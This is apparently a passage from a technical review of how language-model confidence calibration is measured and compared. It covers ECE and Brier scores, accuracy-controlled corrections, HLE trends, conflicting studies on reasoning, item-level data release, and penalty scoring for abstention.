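### How accuracy changes the scores

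If a model gives every answer confidence q and has accuracy a, all its answers fall in one bin, so

$$\text{ECE} = |a - q|$$

Its right answers each have a squared error of (1−q)² and its wrong answers q², so

$$\text{Brier} = a(1-q)^2 + (1-a)q^2 = q^2 + a(1-2q)$$

For any q above 0.5, the Brier score improves as accuracy rises. ECE improves with accuracy only while the model is overconfident:

| Confidence in every answer | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
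|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.18 |

A model that always says 60% gets a worse ECE and a better Brier score when its accuracy rises from 60% to 90%.

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* extends the argument to models whose confidence varies. Let μ₁ be a model's average confidence in its right answers and μ₀ its average confidence in its wrong ones. Its confidence gap is then

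$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,\mu_0 - a\,(1-\mu_1)$$

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Suppose its confidence averages 90% on right answers (μ₁) and 80% on wrong answers (μ₀). Each extra point of accuracy then lowers the ECE by 0.9 points, even if both averages stay the same.

### The accuracy-controlled study

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, published in June 2026, tested how much this matters for real models. It compared eight pairs. Three pairs each had a small and a large model from the same family: Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B), Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and gpt-oss (20B and 120B). Each of the other five pairs used a single model with more and less reasoning: Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B with thinking on or off, and both gpt-oss models at high or low effort.

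Each pair answered questions from five datasets. TriviaQA (1,500 questions) and FreshQA (600) test factual knowledge. GPQA Diamond (198), the reasoning part of LiveBench (200) and three technical subjects from MMLU-Pro (2,841) mostly test reasoning. The researchers measured confidence with stated percentages, P(True) and agreement among ten sampled responses, for 120 comparisons in total.

Across the 40 combinations of pair and dataset, the correlation between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE was −0.67, with a 95% interval from −0.81 to −0.45. The bigger a model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other model's. The comparisons may still have been fair, because the same correlation would appear if more accurate models really were better calibrated. The interval is probably too narrow, since some models appear in several pairs.

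To separate the two explanations, the study proposes three corrections, which it calls ACE, for accuracy-controlled evaluation:

- **Same-outcome questions:** Keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. This typically kept 78% of the questions, and never less than 55%.
- **Reweighting:** Keep every question, but count the more accurate model's right answers for less and its wrong answers for more, until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's.
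- **Shared answers:** Have each model rate both models' answers, so that they judge the same set.

The study recommends reweighting as the default, with same-outcome questions as a check.

### Reweighting on a small example

To lower a model's accuracy from a to a target t, the evaluator weights each right answer by t/a and each wrong answer by (1−t)/(1−a). Suppose the two models that always say 95% each answer 100 questions, and the more accurate one gets 90 right and 10 wrong. To lower its accuracy to 60%, the evaluator weights each right answer by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and each wrong answer by 0.4/0.1, or 4. The 90 right answers now count as 60 and the 10 wrong ones as 40. The model's ECE becomes 0.35, the same as the other model's, as intended.

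The corrections can disagree on real data. These are the ECEs for Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, using stated percentages:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.4% | 71.7% |
| ECE, uncorrected | 32.8% | 20.6% |
| ECE, same-outcome questions | 27.0% | 27.6% |
| ECE, reweighted | 32.8% | 40.0% |
| ECE, shared answers | 28.4% | 18.6% |

The larger model is clearly ahead without correction and with shared answers, clearly behind after reweighting, and nearly tied with the smaller model on same-outcome questions.

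### How often the rankings change

A ranking reversal occurs when the model with the better uncorrected score has the worse corrected score. In the size comparisons, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53% (8 of 15 comparisons, from three pairs and five datasets), depending on the metric, the correction and the confidence source. In the comparisons of thinking with non-thinking modes, the rate reached 65% for repeated sampling with shared answers. For stated percentages, it reached 60% with reweighting and 50% with same-outcome questions.

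Only 28.3% of the 120 ECE rankings held under all three corrections. Reweighting and same-outcome questions gave the same result for 79.2% of the 120 rankings, while the shared-answers correction was more often the only one to reverse a ranking. Reversals were much rarer when the two models' accuracies were within 10 points of each other, but beyond 10 points they did not increase steadily with the gap.

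Many of the reversals could be due to chance. There were 720 comparisons, counting each correction separately for ECE and the Brier score, and 265 of them reversed. When the researchers resampled the questions, only 122 of these stayed reversed in at least 95% of the samples. A stricter test counted a reversal only if the uncorrected and corrected differences were both clearly distinguishable from zero. Under this test, at least one correction reversed the ECE ranking in 26% of the 120 cases, down from 72%, and the Brier score ranking in 38%, down from 70%.

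Reweighting can increase noise by giving a few wrong answers much more weight. On LiveBench, gpt-oss-120b got 93% right at high effort and 69% at low effort. After reweighting, its 14 wrong answers at high effort carry 31% of the weight. Most comparisons lost little precision, but in the worst case the weighted sample was only as informative as an unweighted sample 14% of its size.

### What the corrections do to a calibrated model

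A more serious problem is that reweighting makes a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose an evaluator reweights model A from the earlier examples to match a model with 60% accuracy. Right answers get a weight of 0.75 and wrong answers a weight of 2:

| A's confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, before | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| 90%, after | 54 | 16 | 77% |
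| 40%, before | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| 40%, after | 6 | 24 | 20% |

A's ECE rises from 0 to 0.15. If the other model assigns 70% confidence to every answer, its ECE is 0.10, so it now ranks ahead of A on ECE. But it is overconfident by 10 percentage points, and its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A still has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.195 compared with 0.25.

Reweighting makes any calibrated model that is sometimes unsure look overconfident. It multiplies the odds of being right by the same factor at every confidence level, here 0.375, without changing the confidence given to each answer, so accuracy falls below confidence everywhere except at 0% and 100%. The study states its assumption that the confidence given to right answers, and to wrong ones, would be comparable at the other accuracy. A model that stayed calibrated on harder questions would break this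 assumption, because it would lower its confidence as its accuracy fell.

If both Qwen2.5 models were overconfident throughout, their uncorrected scores imply average confidences of about 74% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. The larger model was 18 points more confident but 30 points more accurate. Reweighting removes its accuracy advantage, so the larger model is penalized for its extra confidence.

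Keeping only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong has a similar effect. Suppose model C answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right. A weaker model answers them with 75% confidence and gets 60 right, all among the 80 that C got right. Their ECEs are 0 and 0.15. Dropping the 20 questions that only C got right leaves 60 that both got right and 20 that both got wrong. Both models have 75% accuracy on these 80 questions, so C's ECE rises to 0.05 and the weaker model's falls to 0.

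Both methods select or weight answers by whether they are correct, which is what confidence is supposed to predict. Dawid's guarantee of calibration therefore does not apply.

Rating shared answers avoids the problem, because neither the pool nor the weights depend on which answers are right. A model still gets its best expected Brier score by giving each answer its true probability. But the test measures a different skill, since up to half of the ratings concern answers that the model did not give. The pool also changes with the opponent, so a model has no single score that applies across comparisons.

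### Matching the questions instead of the answers

An evaluator can also control for difficulty by changing which questions count, without looking at whether the tested model got each one right. Grimbly (2026) used this approach to compare languages in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*. Seven open models answered MMLU questions in English and in professional translations into 16 African languages. The AUROC of token probabilities was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where accuracy was half as high.

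Grimbly discarded right English answers at random until the accuracies matched, and the difference in AUROC did not change. Discarding answers this way is a form of reweighting, which can change AUROC only by chance, because AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each. Model A's AUROC, for example, is 0.75 before and after reweighting. An evaluator who worries only about the mix of right and wrong answers can therefore use AUROC without correction.

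AUROC depends on which questions are in the test. When Grimbly matched accuracy by keeping only the hardest English questions, the AUROC gap between English and the African languages almost disappeared, because confidence was also poor at separating right from wrong answers on those English questions. ECE for the African languages was 0.19 higher than for all the English questions, but 0.09 lower than for the hardest ones.

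Grimbly also compared the languages within groups of questions that were equally hard in English, judged by the errors of up to 5,226 other models. Between 54% and 91% of the AUROC gap remained, depending on how the groups were weighted and how difficulty was measured. Accuracy was still lower in the African languages at nearly every level of difficulty, so the result cannot show whether the models' confidence was worse or the translated questions were harder. Grimbly recommends reporting the adjusted gap beside the raw one, along with the questions and difficulty score used to calculate it.

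### Which question each comparison answers

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected ECE | How wrong would a user be to take this model's confidence at face value? |
| Same-outcome questions | When both models succeed or both fail, whose confidence fits the outcome better? |
| Reweighting | How would the scores compare at equal accuracy if each model kept its present confidence in right and wrong answers? |
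| Shared answers | Which model is better at rating a fixed set of answers? |
| Questions of equal difficulty | Does the difference remain on questions that other models find equally hard? |

A user choosing between the two models that always say 95% should use the uncorrected score. The stated confidence is off by 35 points for one model and 5 points for the other, and it doesn't matter to the user that the improvement came from better answers. A researcher who wants to know whether a training method improved a model's confidence needs more than the uncorrected score, because a method that only taught the model more facts could lower ECE by the same amount.

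To compare models that differ in accuracy, a benchmark can publish each model's accuracy together with its average confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. Model A averages 85% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, while model B averages 99% in both cases. These figures show whether a model's confidence differs when it is wrong, and a reader can use them in the formula for the confidence gap to calculate the gap at any other accuracy. Reporting them also avoids giving a calibrated model a bad score based on a hypothetical test.

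Correcting for accuracy or achieving a low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful for filtering. Grimbly fitted a separate confidence correction for each African language, which cut the average ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05. But a model that had to match its English error rate could still answer only about 7.5% of the questions, because the correction didn't change the order of its confidence values.

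### Random confidence on HLE

Han and colleagues' experiment with random confidence on HLE shows the effect of accuracy in its purest form:

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3-mini (text-only questions) | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |

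The calibration error of the random numbers falls by 9 points from o1 to o3 only because o3 is more accurate, since the numbers contain no information about either model's answers.

Three of the four models did much worse than random numbers, and o3 roughly tied with them, which does not make its confidence values worthless. They averaged 55%, further from o3's accuracy than the random numbers' average of 50%, but their error was slightly lower. They must therefore have been either less spread out than the random numbers or somewhat related to which answers were right. Shuffling o3's confidence values among its answers would be a better baseline, because it would keep their average and spread and remove only their connection to the answers.

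Random confidence scores also get harder to beat as accuracy approaches 50%, because their average is then close to the accuracy. For accuracies between 45% and 55%, the earlier formula gives them a calibration error of about 27% to 28% if the script skips the 100 most confident answers. The most accurate model on the leaderboard has an error of 39%, which is worse than random, while the second-placed model's error of 20% is better.

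### Why calibration error on HLE has fallen

According to Scale Labs, the models on HLE in early 2025 had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. To see how much of the fall in calibration error since then comes from better answers, a reader can add each model's accuracy to its calibration error. If a model is overconfident by a similar amount on most answers, the sum is close to its average confidence. For each of the four OpenAI models above, the sum is within 3 points of the model's actual average confidence.

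The August 2025 version of Scale Labs' leaderboard provides a midpoint. The last row here covers the ten most accurate current entries that have a calibration error:

| | Average accuracy | Average calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten least accurate entries, all listed by August 2025 | 5% | 83% | 88% |
| Ten most accurate entries in August 2025 | 18% | 60% | 78% |
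| Ten most accurate entries now | 42% | 44% | 86% |

Between the first row and the last, calibration error fell by 39 points and accuracy rose by 38. Average confidence hardly changed, so higher accuracy accounts for almost all of the fall. Since August 2025, the leading models have become 24 points more accurate, but their calibration error has fallen by only 16 points because their confidence also rose.

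The sum overstates average confidence if a model is far more overconfident on some answers than on others, and newer models may vary more. If the overconfidence of today's top ten varied between bins with a standard deviation of 20 points, their average confidence would be about 80%, and higher accuracy would still account for roughly four-fifths of the narrowing since the earliest models.

The reason calibration error fell differs between developers. *AI Models Score 38.3% on a Test Designed to Be Unsolvable*, a March 2026 news summary, reports an accuracy of 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the August 2025 leaderboard entry with that accuracy has a calibration error of 72%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Scale Labs lists an accuracy of 46.4% and a calibration error of 51%. The implied average confidence rose from 94% to 97%, so the fall in error came entirely from higher accuracy. From OpenAI's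 o1 to GPT-5.4 Pro, which has an accuracy of 44.3% and an error of 38%, the error fell by 45 points. About 36 of those points match the rise in accuracy, and the other 9 reflect lower confidence. From o1 to o3, higher accuracy accounted for 12 points of the fall in error and lower confidence for about 38.

The second-placed model and third-placed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview show the clearest sign of a real difference in confidence. Their accuracies are almost equal, so their calibration errors of 20% and 51% can be compared without adjusting for accuracy. Without the second-placed model's AUROC, however, we can't tell whether it is also better at recognizing its mistakes.

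If other models' stated confidence stays at about 90%, their calibration errors will keep falling as their accuracy rises. At 80% accuracy, such a model would have a gap of only 10 points between confidence and accuracy, even if its confidence were the same for wrong answers as for right ones.

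## Comparing calibration results across studies

The entries on HLE's leaderboard use the same prompt, questions and formula. Separate studies often differ in all three, so they can reach opposite conclusions about, for example, whether models become better calibrated when they reason for longer before answering.

### Four studies of reasoning and calibration

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts from the same four model families. It reports that the reasoning model had the better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set.

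Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens and reported that longer thinking made it overconfident.

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, also concludes that reasoning harms calibration. Nel's benchmark, KalshiBench, has 300 questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade on future events. All closed after the training cutoffs of the five models tested. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had the worst ECE, 0.395, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the best, 0.120.

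ConfidenceBench gives a mixed answer. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort.

| | Yoon and colleagues | Lacombe and colleagues | KalshiBench | GPT-5 on ConfidenceBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varied | Reasoning model or ordinary counterpart | Thinking budget of one model | Five companies' models | Reasoning effort of one model |
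| Task | Factual and multiple-choice questions | Guess the confidence label that experts chose | Predict yes or no | Multiple-choice questions |
| Elicitation | Ten phrases, each with a range | None, since the label is the answer | 0 to 100 that the outcome is "yes" | 0 to 100 that the answer is right |
| Metric | ECE, Brier, AUROC | Average error on a 0–3 scale | ECE, Brier | Brier, ECE |
| Bins | Ten classes | None | Ten, equal width | Ten, equal width |
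| Accuracy | 24–86% | 36–45% on climate, 62–67% on cancer | 64–69% | 75–77% |
| Questions | 1,000 from each of six sets | 300 on climate, 1,053 on cancer | 300 | 200, asked three times |
| Effect of more reasoning | Better | Worse | Worse | Unclear |

### Why they disagree

Much of KalshiBench's result comes from a misunderstanding between the prompt and the models. The prompt asks for a prediction of "yes" or "no", and then for confidence that the answer is "yes". A model that is 90% sure of "no" should therefore write 10. Most of the models often wrote 90 instead, as the published counts show:

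| | Predicted "no" | Stated less than 50% | ECE | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12.3 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 16.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 14.8 points |

If a model correctly predicts "no" and gives its confidence as 95%, the ECE calculation treats this as a 95% forecast of something that did not happen. GPT-5.2 reported confidence this way throughout. The reliability table lists its accuracy at 90% confidence or more as 34%, but that column actually holds the share of "yes" outcomes. Elsewhere, Nel reports that only 28% of GPT-5.2's predictions above 90% confidence were wrong.

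The last column of the table avoids the problem because it uses Nel's figures for average confidence, which match a calculation that counts a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence in "no". By this measure, GPT-5.2 is 15 points overconfident and no worse than Qwen3, given a margin of error of about 5 points on each gap. The published error rates suggest that if the other scores were also calculated from confidence in the model's own answers, GPT-5.2's ECE would be about 0.15 and its Brier score would be about 0.25 instead of 0.433. Always stating the 40% base rate would give a Brier score of 0.24, so Nel's finding that GPT-5.2 did far worse than the base rate would mostly disappear too.

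KalshiBench can't isolate the effect of reasoning on calibration. GPT-5.2 looks more overconfident than Claude, but the two models come from different companies and differ in much more than the length of their reasoning. Every model was also prompted to reason before answering.

Lacombe and colleagues isolated the effect of the thinking budget by changing nothing else, but they measured how well a model guesses experts' confidence in climate statements, rather than calibration in the usual sense. The statements come from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which label many findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The model has to guess each statement's label without seeing it. If the label is "medium" and the model guesses "high", the researchers count the model as overconfident. They did not ask the model how confident it was in its guess.

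By this measure, Gemini's overconfidence on the climate statements rose from 6% with no thinking to 21% with a budget of 384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 41.7% with no thinking to a peak of 45.0%, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. With 300 statements, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the early gain could be due to chance. The study shows that a moderate amount of thinking can make a model overstate scientific consensus. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites it more broadly, as evidence that extended reasoning worsens confidence calibration.

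Yoon and colleagues have the best evidence, because they asked models for confidence in their own answers and included factual questions on which reasoning does little to improve accuracy. On one of these sets, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart, yet its ECE was 0.037 lower and its AUROC 0.078 higher, so higher accuracy can't explain either improvement.

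The reasoning models' Brier scores improved steadily as the researchers left in more of the reasoning before cutting it off. Editing one model's reasoning to remove the alternatives it had considered and the steps it had retraced raised its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161.

The count of 33 out of 36 is less reliable. Two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical results to three decimal places on every metric for all six question sets, which suggests a copying error. The full tables also contain a fourth exception, on MMLU-Pro mathematics, where R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE was 0.105 and its counterpart's was 0.094.

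The reasoning models' ECE advantage depends on the confidence scale. When models stated a number instead of choosing one of ten phrases, the reasoning model no longer had the lower ECE in three of the four pairs tested on NonambigQA, a set of factual questions. It kept the lower ECE in all four pairs on TriviaQA.

### What survives

The firmest conclusion is that reasoning models' confidence better separates their right answers from their wrong ones. In Yoon and colleagues' four pairs, the reasoning model had the higher AUROC in all 24 comparisons, on both factual sets and whether it stated its confidence as a phrase, a number or both. In these comparisons, the models always chose their most likely next token. When R1-Distill-Qwen sampled its tokens at random instead, its small advantage disappeared. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* similarly found that reasoning models'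 confidence was more strongly correlated with their actual chance of being right.

Whether reasoning lowers ECE is less certain, because the result changes with the scale and, on harder tasks, partly reflects higher accuracy. There is no good evidence that a model that already reasons becomes better calibrated by reasoning more. When Yoon and colleagues forced models to continue by adding "Wait," to the end of their reasoning, calibration did not reliably improve.

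GPT-5's results are similar. Its Brier scores at standard and high effort differ by 0.004, which is less than the standard deviations between runs that ffrench-Constant and colleagues found (0.006 and 0.010). Low effort looks worse, but its score varied by 0.016 between runs and the test has only 200 questions. The three ECEs (0.078, 0.067 and 0.076) are indistinguishable.

None of the four studies shows that longer reasoning makes a model more overconfident in its own answers. Longer reasoning may still do so on some tasks.

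### Obstacles to comparing any two studies

The source of the confidence scores can change which model looks better, as it did with Yang and colleagues' three open models. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Ministral-3-3B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4.1 had the higher AUROC with P(True), 0.708 to 0.572, but Ministral had the higher AUROC with token probabilities adjusted for length, 0.565 to 0.527. The two methods also rated different answers, because the token-probability method chose the best of four samples.

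Calibration results also depend on the answer format. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested GPT-4o on SimpleQA questions with and without four answer options. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.450 without options and 0.037 with them, while its accuracy rose from 35% to 73%. If GPT-4o was overconfident at every confidence level in both formats, its average confidence was about 80% without options and 77% with them. In that case, nearly all of the drop in ECE came from higher accuracy in the easier format.

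Even changing the scale on which a model states its confidence can have a large effect on its measured calibration. R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.042 when it chose among ten phrases and 0.184 when it wrote a number, although its accuracy hardly changed. Models also use numerical scales differently. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 91% of the non-reasoning models' stated confidences were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models. If a score depends on how software treats ties and bin edges, that treatment will therefore affect the two groups' results differently.

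Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that calibration stays stable as models get smaller, but the metric they call "Calibration-AUC" is AUROC, which measures discrimination. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that small models are far more overconfident than large ones.

Accuracy scores for the same model can also differ between studies. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8, which differ because the evaluators used different software. If the model's average confidence was the same both times, its confidence gap (average confidence minus accuracy) would differ by about 15 points.

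A difference in sampling temperature can noticeably change a model's measured calibration. When Yoon and colleagues raised the temperature from zero to the recommended 0.6, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.070. Temperature can also vary between models within a study. In *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, which compared models' factual knowledge and calibration in nine languages, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the DeepSeek models at 0.7 and the models they hosted locally at almost zero.

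Access to tools can matter far more. Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed 48.7% of the climate labels correctly without web search and 89.3% with it. Lacombe and colleagues attribute the improvement to better evidence, but the reports are online and print the label right after each statement, so the model may have found the answers there.

KalshiBench uses only questions that closed after the latest training cutoff of any model in the comparison. This keeps the outcomes out of the models' training data, but adding a model with a later cutoff changes which questions are eligible for all of them. The published results cover 46 days in October and November 2025, and a later version would cover different events, which might be easier or harder to predict.

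Studies can use different subsets of the same fixed benchmark. Kapikiran and colleagues report MMLU results on the validation set of 1,531 questions, while most published MMLU scores are from the test set of about 14,000.

Phan and colleagues' original HLE results include Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google withdrew from its API in September 2025, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic withdrew a month later. Outside researchers can no longer use those APIs to test either model with a different confidence prompt or on HLE's reworded questions.

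### What item-level release would solve

Evaluators could remove some of these obstacles by publishing a row for each response, with the question's identifier, the model's answer and confidence, and whether the answer was correct. Anyone could then compute ECE with any bins, the Brier score, AUROC and error bars. For KalshiBench, readers could use these rows to replace the estimates above with exact figures in a few minutes.

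Such data would also help when question sets change. If two studies share some questions, a reader could compare the models on those alone. If a benchmark corrects an answer key, its organizers could regrade the saved answers, including those from retired models. They could not regrade answers to a question that had been reworded, because the models answered the old version.

Data from many models can also reveal bad questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compared the results of 66 models on 567 MMLU questions. On a few questions, models that did well on the rest of the test did worse than weaker models. Questions like these should be checked for wrong answer keys.

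Releasing item-level results would not make different confidence signals comparable. A file of stated percentages can't show what P(True) would have been or how the model would have responded to another prompt, and it can't remove differences in temperature or tools. Item-level results would have exposed the problem with KalshiBench, but they would not have settled the dispute about reasoning, because the studies tested different things.

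Releasing the data would almost completely solve the problem of formulas and partly solve the problems of subsets and retired models. To overcome the remaining obstacles, evaluators need to agree on methods before testing, or at least clearly record what each of them did.

Publishing questions and answers lets them leak into training data, which is the usual objection to releasing item-level results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* suggests holding back some questions, giving access only to verified researchers or releasing data after a delay. Calibration metrics need neither the questions nor the answers, so a private benchmark such as ConfidenceBench has an easier option. It could publish only identifiers, confidences and correctness labels, which would let outsiders recompute every score, though not check the answer key.

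The extra work is modest for a single evaluator because they have already generated the responses. Combining data from many evaluators is harder because someone has to convert the formats, check the files and pay for storage.

### Who already releases such data

The Metacognitive Profile Atlas is the best example in calibration research of publishing responses and code, which made it possible to find its error with default confidence values. Among general benchmarks, Stanford's HELM publishes results for individual questions.

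Two newer projects collect such results in a common format. OpenEval, which accompanies *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Every Eval Ever covers more models but mostly holds overall scores. By May 2026 it had more than 200,000 of these scores, from 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Contributors can attach a file with the prompt, output and score for each question. Batzner and colleagues provide programs that convert results from HELM and two other widely used evaluation tools.

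Archives of saved model responses are less useful for calibration than their size suggests. A saved response includes a confidence percentage only if the prompt asked for one, and most benchmark prompts do not. Every Eval Ever records each metric's type and range, and whether lower is better. Those fields alone would not distinguish an ECE computed with 10 bins from one computed with 15, so contributors need to add the formula themselves.

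### A reporting standard

Evaluation Cards, a website that works with Every Eval Ever's data, already asks evaluators to disclose the decoding settings, reasoning budget, output length, software version, context handling, test set and number of attempts. A calibration benchmark could adopt that list and add what is specific to confidence:

| What to publish | Why |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, what the confidence refers to, and how many responses contradict that definition | GPT-5.2 predicted "no" 231 times on KalshiBench but stated less than 50% only once |
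| The source of the confidence, its scale and the answer format | GPT-4.1 and Ministral-3-3B swap places when the source changes |
| Accuracy and average confidence beside every calibration score | GPT-4o's ECE fell by 0.41 with answer options, mostly because it got more answers right |
| The formula, bins and software version, with AUROC labelled as discrimination | "Calibration-AUC" does not measure calibration |
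| The exact model version, provider, test date, temperature, reasoning budget and tools | Temperature changed R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE, and web search nearly doubled Gemini's accuracy |
| The dataset version and the identifiers of all scored questions | KalshiBench's questions depend on the newest model tested |
| A row for each response with its confidence, label and any value the software filled in, plus the answer if the benchmark is public | Nobody can rerun a retired model, but anyone can rescore its saved responses |
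| New results for at least one older model whenever the questions change | Without a model in common, a change in scores could come from the questions or the models |

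## Scoring "I don't know" as an alternative

Reporting calibration alongside accuracy leaves accuracy as the main score. Researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that the main score itself has to change, because developers optimize it and it rewards guessing (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, is about hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states as fact.

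### Why a separate column may change little

Ordinary accuracy scoring gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so a model never raises its expected score by abstaining (declining to answer). Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE, and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding a few hallucination tests can outweigh so many benchmarks that favor guessing.

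*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the paper that *Nature* published in April, gives an example. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Accuracy ranks o4-mini higher, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first comparison was therefore due to its abstentions.

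HLE offers some support for their view. It has reported calibration error alongside accuracy since 2025, yet the implied average confidence of today's leading models is about the same as that of the earliest ones. But this is only one leaderboard, and it ranks by accuracy, so it can't show what would happen if every benchmark reported calibration.

Asking for a confidence number removes some of the conflict between accuracy and honesty. On HLE, a model can give its best guess and state 5% confidence without hurting its accuracy or calibration score. But a model that has learned to always answer will probably also guess in a chat window, where users see the guess without the confidence number.

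### Two extreme cases

Kalai and colleagues also object to treating calibration error as a sign of hallucination, as the HLE team loosely did. They describe two imaginary models:

| | Always wrong, 0% confidence | Always right, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinates | On every question | Never |
| Accuracy | 0% | 100% |
| Calibration error | 0% | 100% |

They are right that calibration error does not measure hallucination, so a drop in calibration error does not show that a model makes fewer false statements. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want calibration reported alongside accuracy, and accuracy distinguishes these two models.

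Both calibration errors also correctly describe the models' confidence. Software that discards low-confidence answers would discard everything from both models, which is right for the model that is always wrong and a serious failure for the one that is always right. Kalai and colleagues reply that withholding a doubtful answer is often better than showing it with a warning, since some users ignore warnings. That is a good reason for an application to act on confidence, but the application needs trustworthy confidence numbers to do so.

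### A stated penalty for wrong answers

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding a scoring rule to each question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, such as 75%. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points.

If the model's answer has probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is

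$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if q is greater than t. Since abstaining scores 0, the model does best by answering when q is above t and abstaining when q is below it.

The next table gives the penalties, along with the average scores that models A, B and C from the earlier examples would get if they acted on their stated confidence:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | A | B | C |
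|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. The *Nature* version has 3.)

At a threshold of 0, the score is ordinary accuracy, and all three models tie. At 0.5 and 0.75, A gains by abstaining on the 20 questions it is unsure of, while B and C answer everything. B's overconfidence shows only at 0.9, where B is 99% confident and keeps answering, while C abstains. A's confidence on its other 80 questions equals this threshold, so it scores 0 whether or not it answers them.

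Exams have long penalized wrong answers, including earlier versions of the SAT and some Indian entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues add that mainstream benchmarks should adopt such penalties and state them in the prompt. The right penalty depends on the use, and if the prompt doesn't state one, the ranking of a cautious model and a bold one will depend on which penalty the evaluator picks. Stating the penalty allows a single model, in principle, to do best at every penalty level.

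### A test on four models

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether such scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. These are the average scores without and with the safeguard:

| | Accuracy | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
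|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
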